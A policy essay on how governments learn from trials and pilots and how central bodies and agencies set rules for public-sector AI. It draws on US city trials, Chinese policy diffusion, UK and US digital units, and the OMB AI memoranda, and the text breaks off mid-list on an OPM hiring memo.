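The trial results should have been easy to act on. The new messages were cheap, city staff had helped write them, and legal and political objections had been settled before each trial began. On average, the messages raised the outcome, such as the share of people who paid, from about 15% to 17%. Years later, 14 of the 15 city contacts who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly.

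The cities nevertheless adopted the tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. They were somewhat more likely to adopt the messages with the largest effects than those with the smallest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

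Whether a city adopted a tested message depended most on whether it already sent a message of that kind. When the trial had changed an existing letter or email, the city adopted the new version 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials). When the trial had created a new message, the city adopted it 12% of the time (6 of 52). The difference was 55 percentage points, while the researchers and Behavioural Insights staff whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict it had expected 11.

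DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap in adoption between existing and new messages to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and changing the words takes little effort. After a trial of a new message, nobody sends it again unless a manager makes it part of someone's work. The researchers did not assign new and existing messages at random, so departments that already sent letters may have differed in other ways. But the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city, and when they looked at online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Cities obtained about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every message that worked.

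City employees gave a similar account. When the researchers asked what would most help them adopt successful messages, the employees ranked priority from decision-makers above money, staff and training, and put stronger evidence and simple reminders last.

A benefits agency that tests an AI safeguard by adding a question to the form its officers already complete will probably keep the question if it works. If the agency instead brings in a second reader for the trial, it may well lose that reader when the trial ends, even if the reader caught more errors. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for what happens after a trial. A central body could take on that role, but so could the head of an agency.

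### What happened when someone told the mayors

The US study leaves open whether results spread more when someone takes them to the person in charge. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. They worked with a national association of municipalities that runs a large convention for mayors.

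In one experiment, 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, could give up some of their chances in a lottery to see the results of a study of early childhood programmes. On average, they were willing to give up chances worth about $36. They would give up more for larger studies, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. On average, they changed their estimates of the programmes' effects after seeing the results, although about a quarter did not.

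The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 municipalities and invited their mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. When the researchers asked local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities that weren't invited were using such letters. Attending the session made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use them.

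The experiment by Hjort and colleagues is probably the clearest evidence that results from elsewhere can change what a government does, because the invitations were random. Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so the effect across all invited municipalities was smaller, at around 4 percentage points, or roughly 33 extra municipalities. Hjort and colleagues note that the session may have worked by reminding mayors about tax collection, or that a plain recommendation without any research might have done as well. Reminder letters are also cheap and simple, and the information came from an association that the mayors trusted.

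When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, although another explanation also fits those figures. In both countries, then, results had most effect when a routine was already in place. The mayors' session also drew the attention of someone who could make the change a priority, which the US city employees had said they lacked. Inside a single government, a central body could do this with little effort by putting trial results in front of agency heads, without having to impose a rule.

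### Chinese pilots

China allows a more direct comparison of central and local rule-making because both happen there on a very large scale. Since 1980, the central government has organised hundreds of pilots, in which selected places try a policy before the centre decides whether to extend it nationwide. This is close to running local trials and then setting common rules.

The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 of these pilots and found that over 80% took place in areas that were richer than average. Local politicians also put extra money and effort into pilots, because a success could help their careers. When a policy went national, poorer areas lacked the same resources, and the extra effort stopped. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, so it overestimated what the policies would do elsewhere. DellaVigna and colleagues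 cite the study as a warning against treating such pilots as randomised trials.

An AI pilot could go wrong in the same way. A government that tests a human-review rule in its best-staffed benefits office, under a manager who hopes for promotion, will learn only how the rule works there. Officers elsewhere may have three times as many cases and simply follow the fraud score. Choosing offices at random would avoid favoring well-staffed ones, but it would not stop managers from trying harder during the trial. Evaluators would therefore have to record how much staff time each office used and check the results again after the trial.

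### Central and local policies in China

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, looked beyond official pilots. They collected 3.7 million government documents and searched the yearly reports of China's prefectures, a level of government between province and county, for the names of specific policies. They traced each name to the first document that used it. This gave them 115,679 policies that prefectures carried out between 2004 and 2020.

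Local governments in China started 82% of these policies, and about a quarter of those later became national policies or official pilots. In an average year, 62.9% of the policies that a prefecture carried out had begun locally without the central government's endorsement. Even policies that the central government started reached an average of only about 16 of the country's 333 prefectures within three years.

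Policies spread partly because they succeeded. Prefectures with similar incomes had more similar policies, as one would expect if officials copied what had worked in places like their own. But when the official who had started a policy left office, the policy's spread slowed by about 42%, although the policy had not changed. Officials had evidently been promoting their own ideas to gain credit for them.

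Rivalry between officials kept some Chinese prefectures from copying useful policies from each other. Local officials compete for promotions, and a leader who adopts a rival's policy helps the rival's reputation. Luo and colleagues found that prefectures had less similar policies when their leaders had similar careers and were therefore competing for the same posts. The effect was small, but it was concentrated among prefectures with similar economies, where copying would have been most useful. Agency heads in any government might have the same reason to ignore each other's good safeguards if they compete for the same budget or senior job.

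President Xi Jinping's government tightened its control after 2013. The share of prefectures' policies that came from the centre rose from about 30% to 42%, and local documents copied central ones more closely. Before 2013, prefecture leaders whose new policies spread widely were more likely to win promotion. That advantage then disappeared, and leaders who adopted central policies quickly became more likely to be promoted.

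To find out whether the change did any good, Luo and colleagues studied industrial policies because these have a clear purpose, which is to help a particular industry grow. They measured how well each policy suited its prefecture. If carmaking received 6% of business investment in a prefecture and 2% in the rest of the country over the previous decade, a policy to promote carmaking there would score 3. A second measure used the strength of the industry's local suppliers.

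Policies that came from the centre scored 18% to 22% lower on fit with local conditions than policies that began locally. Wind power, for example, first grew in the north-west, where wind is strong and land is cheap. After 2013, central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which have less wind and too few power lines, and some of the wind farms there stood idle. On the investment measure, a policy that suited its prefecture better by one standard deviation led to about 29% more industrial output and 19% more patents. On the supplier measure, the gains were about 8% and 9%.

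### Adding up the costs and gains

Central control made policies fit worse, but it also removed much of the distortion from rivalry. Before 2013, each additional rival among the 30 prefectures with the most similar incomes reduced the average fit of a prefecture's industrial policies by 0.74%. Afterwards, this effect disappeared, because adopting a central policy does not give a rival any credit. Luo and colleagues put both effects into a rough calculation:

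| | Worse fit of central policies | Less distortion from rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policies affected | 2,562 that changed from local to central | 9,376 local policies a year |
| Change in fit | 22% lower | 0.02 higher on the fit measure |
| Industrial output per year | 580 billion yuan lost | 121 billion yuan gained |
| Exports per year | 437 billion yuan lost | 91 billion yuan gained |
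| Patent filings per year | 10,486 lost | 2,194 gained |

The losses are nearly five times the gains. This is the strongest evidence in the literature that central design can produce larger losses than gains, but it supports only a limited conclusion about AI rules.

The calculation covers only industrial policy, because Luo and colleagues had no common way to measure the success of policies as different as school meals and environmental rules. It measures success by output, exports and patents, which are the government's own goals and leave out harm to the public. An industry that grew quickly while polluting the next prefecture would count as a success. Luo and colleagues found that the centre was more likely than local governments to promote industries that matter for national security and polluting industries, where central coordination might limit the damage to neighbouring areas. They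 found no sign that the centre chose industries with better long-term prospects. Other changes in China's economy after 2013 may have affected the results.

How well a policy fits local conditions probably matters less for some AI rules than for industrial policy. An agency can publish a list of its AI systems even if it has no data science team, while a prefecture needs wind to run a profitable wind farm. The Chinese evidence applies best to rules whose effect depends on local conditions, such as how many cases a human reviewer can handle in a day. It is much less relevant to common definitions or a ban on a dangerous product.

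The policies also spread slowly. When the centre took up a local policy, it did so an average of 5.7 years after the policy began. A policy took about 5.4 years to reach half of the places that eventually adopted it. An AI safeguard that spread at this speed would reach the last agencies long after vendors had replaced the system it was meant for.

For years, China's central government encouraged local experimentation by rewarding officials whose ideas spread. When it stopped, they turned to carrying out central policies. A government that wants its agencies to test AI safeguards would therefore need to reward officials for doing so, as well as permit it.

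### How AI laws spread among US states

State legislatures have passed many AI laws in a short time, which should make these laws useful for studying whether states learn from each other, but there is still little research on how they spread. DellaVigna and Kim's data end in 2020, before most of the laws existed. In *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, and that Democratic and liberal legislators were more likely to support AI bills that protect consumers.

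These findings concern conditions inside each state. They fit the wider pattern that party predicts what a state adopts, but they cannot show that any state acted because of another's results. States with similar economies and legislators would pass similar laws even if they never looked at each other, which is the objection Volden and colleagues raised.

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. It closely resembled a bill that had just failed in Connecticut. That bill's sponsor had helped lead a group of legislators from many states who were working on common language. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill early in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect, so Virginia's legislators cannot have learned from its results. They could have learned from the debate over it, but the most likely explanation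 for the similarity is imitation, with help from a network of legislators.

Laws about governments' own AI spread in much the same way. Vermont passed a law in 2022 that required an inventory of the state's automated decision systems, and California, Connecticut and Texas passed similar requirements in 2023. Those three states had little time to see what Vermont's inventory had achieved. They could also have copied a presidential order of December 2020 that required federal agencies to list their AI uses. The four state laws may therefore be similar because they drew on the same federal example, not because the states followed each other.

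A study could show whether states learn from each other's AI laws if it recorded the laws' effects. Volden's work on abandoned welfare policies suggests a method. A researcher would pair states that have the same AI rule, find cases where the rule failed in one state, and check whether the other changed or repealed its own. States would have to measure failure in comparable ways, for example by counting the benefit payments that an automated system wrongly stopped. The welfare study could use employment and poverty figures for every state, but no equivalent data exist yet on the harms of government AI.

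## What central digital agencies have managed to do

The case for central rules depends on the centre having enough authority to make departments follow them and enough skill to write them well. The record of central digital agencies tests whether it has both. Since 2011, governments have created these units to set digital standards, build shared services or control technology spending. The agencies have worked mostly on websites, payments and IT contracts, so their record is only indirect evidence about AI, but it is long enough to show what happens to a central unit after its first successes.

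### Four ways to influence a department

A central unit can control a department's spending, set standards the department must meet, build products for departments to share, or lend them staff. If a department wants to buy a fraud-scoring tool, a unit that controls spending can hold up the purchase until the department produces test results. A unit that sets standards can demand the tests, but it needs a penalty for departments that skip them. A unit that builds products can offer a tool it has already tested and hope the department prefers it. A unit that lends staff can send an evaluator, whose advice the department is free to ignore.

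*Digital government units* (Clarke, 2020) compares the first six of these units, using public documents and five interviews with officials at GDS, the UK's unit. The table shows the powers of the five national units in their early years.

| Unit | Spending | Standards | Shared products | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS (UK, 2011) | Approved departments' IT spending | Binding, as a condition of funding | GOV.UK website, Verify sign-in | Posted some to departments |
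| Digital Transformation Agency (Australia, 2015) | Reviewed large IT projects | Binding | Government-wide website | Hosted officials from departments |
| US Digital Service (2014) | No control | Optional | Login.gov sign-in | Sent teams to agencies |
| 18F (US, 2014) | No control | Optional | Tools for small purchases | Agencies paid for its teams |
| Canadian Digital Service (2017) | No control | Optional | Code that others could reuse | Joined projects when departments asked |

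The units' instructions to departments reflected these differences. GDS told departments that they "must" report four performance measures to pass an assessment, while the American units said their web design standards were "not a requirement". The units also differed in size, with 653 staff at GDS in 2017 and 19 at the new Canadian unit.

### Spending controls in Britain

By 2009 the UK government was spending at least £16 billion a year on IT, much of it through long contracts that departments had signed separately with a few large suppliers. A parliamentary committee called this arrangement "a recipe for rip-offs". The Government Digital Service (GDS) started work in 2011 with Francis Maude as its minister and Mike Bracken as its head. Its GOV.UK site replaced 1,882 government websites within three years. Departments also needed its approval for digital spending above £100,000.

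GDS's supporters often cite the money that these controls saved. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) put the reported savings at £1.3 billion since 2011. A Cabinet Office answer to a member of parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, breaks down most of this sum by year: £365 million in 2012–13 (including some other savings), £91 million in 2013–14, £391 million in 2014–15 and £339 million in 2015–16. The government's internal auditors checked these figures for the National Audit Office.

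Larger claims are less well supported. GDS said it had saved £1.7 billion in 2014 alone, but UKAuthority's *Audit shows £1.7 billion in reduced costs for 2014-15 against 2009-10* attributes that sum to digital and technology work in general. The largest part that the audit credited to GDS was £391 million from controls, cancelled projects and IT strategy. The Cabinet Office group that published the audit was also responsible for GDS. The National Audit Office had already criticised how GDS calculated its IT savings for 2013–14, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method*. The controls therefore probably saved hundreds of millions of pounds in most years, though any estimate depends on a guess about what departments would otherwise have spent.

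The controls also took up a lot of time. In 2015–16, requests for up to £1 million took 47% of the hours GDS staff spent on controls and produced 1% of the savings. From April 2017, GDS tried having the Department for Work and Pensions submit a forward list of projects instead of asking for approval one by one. According to GDS, this saved the department's teams thousands of hours.

Spending controls would be a weak check on AI, because the risk of an AI tool has little to do with its price. Exempting small purchases would have saved GDS almost half of its reviewing time at little financial cost, but it would also let through a free chatbot that gave claimants wrong advice. Spending controls also apply only when a department asks for money, so they would not catch a vendor changing the model behind a fraud score under an existing contract.

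### How GDS lost influence

Departments soon resisted GDS. Clarke quotes a departmental digital manager who said in 2013 that GDS staff "think they're doing God's work". Several GDS leaders left from 2015 onwards, and observers partly blamed disputes with departments over spending and control.

Shared products met resistance too. GDS wanted departments to use Verify, its service for checking people's identity online. According to ITPro's *Spending watchdog questions GDS's digital transformation credentials*, none of the nine departments due to join by the end of 2016 did so, and nine of the 12 existing users also offered people another way to sign in. Low take-up meant Verify needed central money for longer and gave its suppliers less reason to cut prices. The National Audit Office concluded that GDS needed to be clearer about its role and to balance "robust assurance" with consultation.

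GDS was also short of skilled staff. Flood (2017) reports in *Cabinet Office Whitehall skills shortage costing taxpayer* that its bill for temporary IT staff rose from £28 million to £44 million in 2016–17 because too few civil servants had the right skills. A central body setting AI rules would face the same shortage.

Department heads surveyed by McKinsey in late 2018 had less confidence in GDS than in any other central function, according to *Organising for Digital Delivery* (2021), a review by the Digital Economy Council, a group of industry advisers. The council also found that GDS's system for monitoring services had fallen into disuse. Only 91 of 777 services (12%) were still sending updates, although GDS had once made reporting a condition of passing its assessments.

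The failure of this reporting system matters more for AI than the arguments over money do. GDS could check a service closely while the department still needed its approval, but it stopped getting information once the service was running. Many faults in AI systems appear only once they are in use. A central rule that requires agencies to monitor a fraud score would need a penalty that still applies after launch, and central staff who read the reports.

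The council recommended leaving delivery to departments and giving a smaller centre the "teeth" to hold them to account. In 2021 the government split GDS in two. A new Central Digital and Data Office took over strategy and spending controls, while GDS kept building shared products.

### Reorganised twice in two years

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) assessed the results in its *State of digital government review* (January 2025), which drew on a survey of leaders in 120 public bodies. DSIT credited the central teams with achievements including One Login, which replaced Verify and had more than three million accounts by October 2024. It expected One Login to bring £1.75 billion in benefits over five years for an investment of about £305 million. But it found that weak sponsorship from senior leaders and uneven funding had kept the central teams from deeper reform.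 The share of outdated systems in central departments had risen from 26% to 28% in a year. Shared purchasing agreements, which departments did not have to use, covered less than half of public sector spending on outside digital suppliers.

The government responded with another merger. According to Horton's *Government offers glimpse of blueprint for digital government* (2025), the new Government Digital Service (GDS) combined the old one with the Central Digital and Data Office, two smaller teams and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for departments. In *Same name new ambitions* (2025), GDS said it would need to "acquire new mandates for reform". It also planned to change how government funds, assures and buys AI.

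The UK Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found that the government's funding approval processes were too complex for experimental technologies and delayed decisions.

Eighteen months later, the merged unit's future was in doubt. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government had a vision for digital services but no plan, and too little data on digital spending to make informed decisions. GDS's early leaders had wanted spending controls largely to provide that data, but the centre still lacked it fifteen years later. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that housed GDS. This raised questions about where GDS would go, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Burnham also scrapped the digital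 identity scheme that the previous government had been introducing, according to James Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026).

The government then put an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Civil Service World reported in August (*Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). That may give AI a stronger sponsor than GDS had. But *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), a commentary in the same magazine, warned that decisions would become harder if different departments handled AI and digital policy.

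### Sponsors and resistance

The British unit's dependence on its minister was typical. For *Digital service teams in government*, Mergel (2019) interviewed 75 people from eight teams in seven countries. Nearly all the teams owed their creation to a political leader, often after an expensive IT failure. Those leaders gave them "air cover" when they made unpopular decisions or faced criticism. A former GDS director told Mergel that the centre of British government was "actually powerless", because departments do most of the work. According to Clarke, early GDS officials feared that a cabinet reshuffle that removed Maude could end the unit.

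Clarke identifies several risks of reform from above. Departments resent losing control of money and hiring. Ministers may have to answer to parliament for a failed service that a central unit designed. Central units can also break rules, as 18F did when it failed to follow its parent agency's IT security procedures. One of its founders replied that the procedures were about compliance, not security. Clarke concludes that strong central control may be the best design in theory but achieve less than persuasion in the long run.

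Some governments have managed with less compulsion. New Zealand had no central digital unit when Clarke wrote, and senior officials from nine agencies coordinated its digital work. Estonia's government follows the principle of asking people for the same information only once, although no law requires it to. Clarke suggests that the methods these governments share with the central units, such as testing services with users and building common components, may explain the successes better than the units do.

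Defenders of a strong centre can point out that digital chiefs in British departments wanted a stronger one. The Digital Economy Council found that they would welcome strong central assurance, and that those hired from outside government were surprised it was missing. They were also frustrated that every department negotiated its own contract for the same software. On this view, departments objected more to GDS's manner than to central power. Clarke thinks that GDS's control might have been more acceptable if its staff had built better relations with departments. Persuasion had not done much for standardisation either, since in 2021 people still had 44 ways to sign in to British government services.

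Verify is a difficult case for these defenders. The council cited it as a project that failed to deliver, so an order to adopt it would have forced every department onto a poor product. The departments that refused were right, at least about that product, and their resistance gave the centre information it would have lost if it could have forced them to adopt it.

Neither study can show which arrangement performs best. Mergel relied on the teams' own accounts and states that the data cannot measure performance. Clarke's interviews were all with GDS officials, and two of the six units were only months old. The studies are better evidence of how central units gain and lose power than of whether they improve services.

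### Closed, renamed and moved

The White House created the US Digital Service after HealthCare.gov, President Obama's health insurance website, failed at its launch in 2013. Clarke warned that such units might struggle to attract staff under a different president. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump renamed the service the United States DOGE Service and gave it the job of carrying out his programme to cut costs and modernise federal software. More than 20 of its remaining staff resigned together in February. On 1 March GSA, the government's purchasing agency, closed 18F, which had about 90 employees.

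The two American units had little formal power over agencies, but this did not protect them. The US Digital Service was useful to a new president because it was already in his executive office and had people who understood agencies' systems. Anyone who proposes a central AI unit with access to every agency's models and data should consider what a later government might do with that access. Login.gov survived the closures and stayed with GSA. Agencies relied on it daily, so it was harder to remove than a team of advisers.

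Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) survived by changing its work. Malcolm Turnbull created it as communications minister and supported it as prime minister until he lost office in 2018. In 2021 the government moved several of the DTA's operating services to other bodies and kept the agency for strategy and oversight of digital investment. That left it well placed to write the national rules for agencies' use of AI.

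Canada took nearly the opposite course. The Canadian Digital Service began inside the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which also writes the directive on automated decisions. One of the unit's founders told Mergel that it was "more of a voluntary mechanism" and did not have "the same sticks" as GDS. In 2023 the government moved the unit to the department that runs benefits and other services for the public, where it continued to build products while the Secretariat remained responsible for the rules. Canada's experience suggests that a government can have binding AI rules without a powerful digital unit if departments already obey its budget office.

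### What the centre now supplies for AI

Central bodies now write guidance on AI, run shared platforms and help departments build tools. GDS published an AI playbook in February 2025 with ten principles for civil servants. The DTA has a binding policy and also issues guidance, including on the transparency statements that agencies must publish.

Several governments also provide AI directly. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try models from several companies at no charge. Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI, a government-controlled platform, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would add a chat assistant for public servants and test it from early 2026. Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the federal government's IT, built an assistant called CANChat.

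In Britain, a DSIT review counted 142 AI uses in four large departments, including 27 digital assistants, 15 of them at the tax authority, and seven uses for detecting fraud across three departments. Only 8% of AI projects showed measurable benefits, and only 16% had cost forecasts. If several departments are building similar assistants and few can say what theirs achieves, one team could test a few versions for all of them. That team would need skilled people, but in 2024 about half of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed.

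The Incubator for AI has tested Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes. In May 2025 the government reported that Consult had analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials had. The trial was useful because officials did the same work for comparison. It provides little evidence about tools that affect individual people, where mistakes are harder to spot and do more harm.

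### A common tool is not a common rule

Giving every agency the same AI platform does not determine how agencies may use it. An officer could use a model on USAi to summarise a report or to recommend whether to stop someone's benefit, and the two uses need very different safeguards. The budget office still sets the federal minimum practices, and each agency has to apply them. A common rule can also cover agencies that use different tools.

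The two choices have different effects when something goes wrong. Suppose a vendor's update gives people with irregular earnings fraud scores that are too high.

| | Agencies buy separate tools | Agencies share one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies choose their own safeguards | The fault affects one agency, and others may never hear of it | The fault affects every agency, but some may catch it because they check in different ways |
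| The centre sets one safeguard | The fault affects one agency, and the safeguard may catch it there | The fault affects every agency, and if the safeguard misses it, all of them miss it |

When agencies share a tool, a faulty update affects all of them, but the fix is also faster because the body that runs the platform can undo the update for everyone. Landau's argument for overlap implies that the worst case is a shared tool with a single safeguard, especially if the team that built the tool also wrote the safeguard.

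Shared platforms and rules can become hard to tell apart in practice. If a platform does not let officers save a decision until they have typed a reason, they must give reasons even though no one has issued a rule requiring it. Agencies that depend on the platform can then test a different safeguard only if its operator lets them change the setting. Running trials through the platform might be the cheapest way to test safeguards, which agencies seldom do on their own. The operator could turn the requirement on in a randomly chosen half of the offices that use the tool, and every office would record its decisions in the same form.

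A platform's records show how often officers use a model and what they ask it, but not whether a claimant wrongly lost a payment. The agency holds that information in appeals, complaints and case files, so a central body that supplies the tool still depends on agencies to learn how it affects people.

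## What agencies have done with discretion

Agencies can use the discretion that central rules leave them to test safeguards or to avoid them. The United States allows a before-and-after comparison because it loosened its common AI rules in 2025 without abolishing them. The Biden administration issued the earlier rules, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (M-24-10), in March 2024. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced them with M-25-21, which introduced the term "high-impact AI". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the government was moving away from a "risk-averse approach", and chief AI officers would now serve as "change agents".

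The case is limited as evidence because the M-24-10 safeguards, which agencies had to apply by 1 December 2024, were compulsory for only four months. M-25-21 then gave agencies another year, until April 2026, to document their safeguards. Agencies also bought much more AI in the meantime. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 961 federal AI contracts in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. If wrongful decisions rose after 2025, it would be hard to tell whether weaker rules or more AI caused the increase. The two memoranda and the agencies' plans do show which duties agencies lost and how they intended to use their discretion.

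### What changed between the two memoranda

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Two, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with extra safeguards for rights | One, "high-impact", with a single set of safeguards |
| Independent review | The chief AI officer, an oversight board or a testing office checks that benefits outweigh risks | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system comments, and a named official signs to accept the risk |
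| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human review and new real-world tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review where feasible, at intervals the agency chooses |
| Public notice | Plain-language description, notice to people who use the service, and notice to anyone the AI harms | No duty to give notice, but people can send feedback where appropriate |
| Opt-outs | Where practicable, except for fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |
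| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, reports to OMB and recertifies every year | The same |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing, with safeguards in place | Exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions |

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud score delays an honest claimant's payment. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. Under M-25-21, the claimant can still get a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, but the agency doesn't have to mention AI. Claimants who don't know a score was involved are less likely to question it, and the agency then loses one of its best sources of information about the tool's errors. The end of the opt-out requirement would not affect this claimant, because it never covered tools used solely to detect fraud.

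Under M-25-21, agencies must now set a schedule for reassessing each system and summarise its costs, and auditors can identify the official who accepted the risk from the signature. But the memo drops the annual test required by M-24-10. If adequate, that test would have revealed within a year that a vendor had changed the model without telling the agency. Agencies must still design their monitoring to detect such changes, though they now decide how often to check.

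OMB also narrowed what agencies are supposed to tell each other. Both administrations used a council of chief AI officers to coordinate agencies. In 2024 its tasks included sharing lessons learned and experience of responding to AI incidents that may have harmed someone. The 2025 list covers templates, technical resources and "exemplary uses", but not failures. Denford and colleagues found that the council had also shrunk from 17 members to nine and drew more heavily on people from cybersecurity and IT operations. They expect agencies to move at different speeds as a result, depending on their technical skills and leadership. They base this forecast mainly on policy documents and members' careers, not on the council's actions.

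### Leaving the category is easier than getting a waiver

The 2024 and 2025 waiver standards both allow a chief AI officer to waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Langevin considers the 2025 standard more permissive, although the wording is the same.

OMB did loosen the criteria for deciding whether a system is risky. Both memoranda list uses that OMB presumes to be risky, such as screening job applicants. In 2024 the presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In 2025 it applies only to AI that is a principal basis for the decision. A tool that ranks applicants for an official to choose from clearly fits the 2024 wording but may not fit the 2025 wording. The 2025 list is also shorter, omitting uses such as measuring people's emotions and detecting cheating by students.

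OMB also made it simpler to take a listed use out of the category. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer passes it to OMB on request. But a summary table in M-25-21 lists these decisions among the things agencies report to OMB, so agencies could read the memo as requiring reports either routinely or only on request. They must still publish a summary of each decision.

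Few agencies seem to have needed waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covers about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies published in autumn 2025. All but three plans discussed waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. This could mean that agencies apply every safeguard to every high-impact system, or that they rarely classify a system as high-impact. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave some support to the second reading, telling FedScoop that agencies have often decided that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly. A low number of waivers is therefore not very reassuring unless somebody also checks the systems that agencies did not classify as high-impact.

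### Pilots that leave no results

M-24-10 exempted AI from its minimum practices if an agency was only evaluating it for purchase or testing it under controlled conditions, but a pilot on real cases had to follow them. M-25-21 exempts such a pilot if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it on a central record, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

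OMB did not limit how many people a pilot can include or how long it can last. The only document the exemption itself requires is the certification, which shows that a pilot took place but not what happened in it. Agencies do not have to say beforehand what question the pilot should answer, compare the tool with anything else, record the result or share it with other agencies. They must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, but they do not have to report a pilot when it starts. An agency that wants to use a fraud-scoring tool without safeguards for six months therefore attracts less attention by calling it a pilot than by asking for a waiver.

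Some general duties still apply. Agencies must list their AI uses once a year, though OMB decides which ones to include. They must share with the rest of government the custom-built code for systems in active use. OMB also wants agencies to reuse each other's "assessments of AI performance", which is possible only when an agency has written one.

Agencies may not even keep the material needed for a later evaluation. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts and outputs may become records if officials rely on them in decisions, but agencies can destroy some of those records as soon as they no longer need them. An evaluator trying to learn after a pilot why a tool had misjudged certain claims might find only the decisions.

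Requiring agencies to file one page at the end of each pilot would fix much of this. The page would give the number of people affected, the comparison used, the errors found, and whether the agency decided to continue or stop. It would cost little compared with the pilot, and it would record failed pilots, which agencies have the least reason to publicise.

### Mission or capacity

Agencies had until the end of September 2025 to publish plans for complying with M-25-21. Four of the plans, as Langevin and FedScoop describe them, show how differently agencies handle the same duties. A difference that would remain if the agencies swapped budgets and staff probably reflects their missions, while one that would disappear reflects their capacity.

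| Agency | What it planned | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Its own risk framework, and a written assessment of the system and its context for each waiver | Mission, helped by capacity |
| General Services Administration | A specialist AI safety team, and waiver requests that go to both the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders | Both |
| Department of Labor | A form that gives each use a risk category, with no waivers expected | Mostly choice |
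| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | Procedures still in development, with no waivers expected | Capacity |

Homeland Security uses AI at borders, in transport security and in law enforcement, so it has good reason to define risks in its own way. But it checks waivers yearly because OMB's M-25-21 requires every agency to do so.

The General Services Administration runs USAi, a shared platform where a mistake could affect many agencies, so a safety team is justified whatever the agency's budget. The agency can also staff such a team more easily than most because it already runs shared technology for the government. It requires a second approval for waivers, which seems to reflect how its leadership is organised more than its mission or capacity.

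Labor keeps its completed assessment forms in an internal repository, and Langevin found no sign that they are public. Canadian departments publish theirs, so Labor seems to have chosen privacy over scrutiny.

The offender supervision agency has the clearest shortage of capacity. It supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., and OMB presumes AI used in decisions about probation and parole to be high-impact. The agency therefore needs more procedure than most agencies but has less. It reported no specific barriers to using AI but mentioned pressure on funding and staff. However, an agency with few AI systems might reasonably put off finishing its waiver procedure until it needs one, so an unfinished procedure does not prove that anyone is at risk.

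These plans describe what agencies intended to do, and the set is incomplete. FedScoop could find neither a plan nor a strategy from nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, and two of the nine mentioned the government shutdown when asked. The plans still show that agencies have different ways of deciding whether a system is high-impact. Energy wrote a checklist, while Transportation relies on a review committee and a database. OMB could compare the procedures by giving both agencies the same ten descriptions of AI systems. If they classified four differently, either OMB's definition is unclear or one of the procedures is poor. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the government has the variety that supporters of agency rules want but has learned little from it.

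### When a second central body interprets the rule

With hiring, agencies used their discretion to be careful. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) thought they were too careful. In OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post, its chief information officer complained that hiring took 87 days on average and that agencies were interpreting the high-impact standard too cautiously. The memorandum he was promoting, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), dates from 27 August 2026. It covers four uses that OPM considers generally not high-impact:

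- drafting job announcements, interview questions and similar material;
- helping officials to evaluate applicants, including by screening résumés;
- checking that a file is complete before a final job offer;
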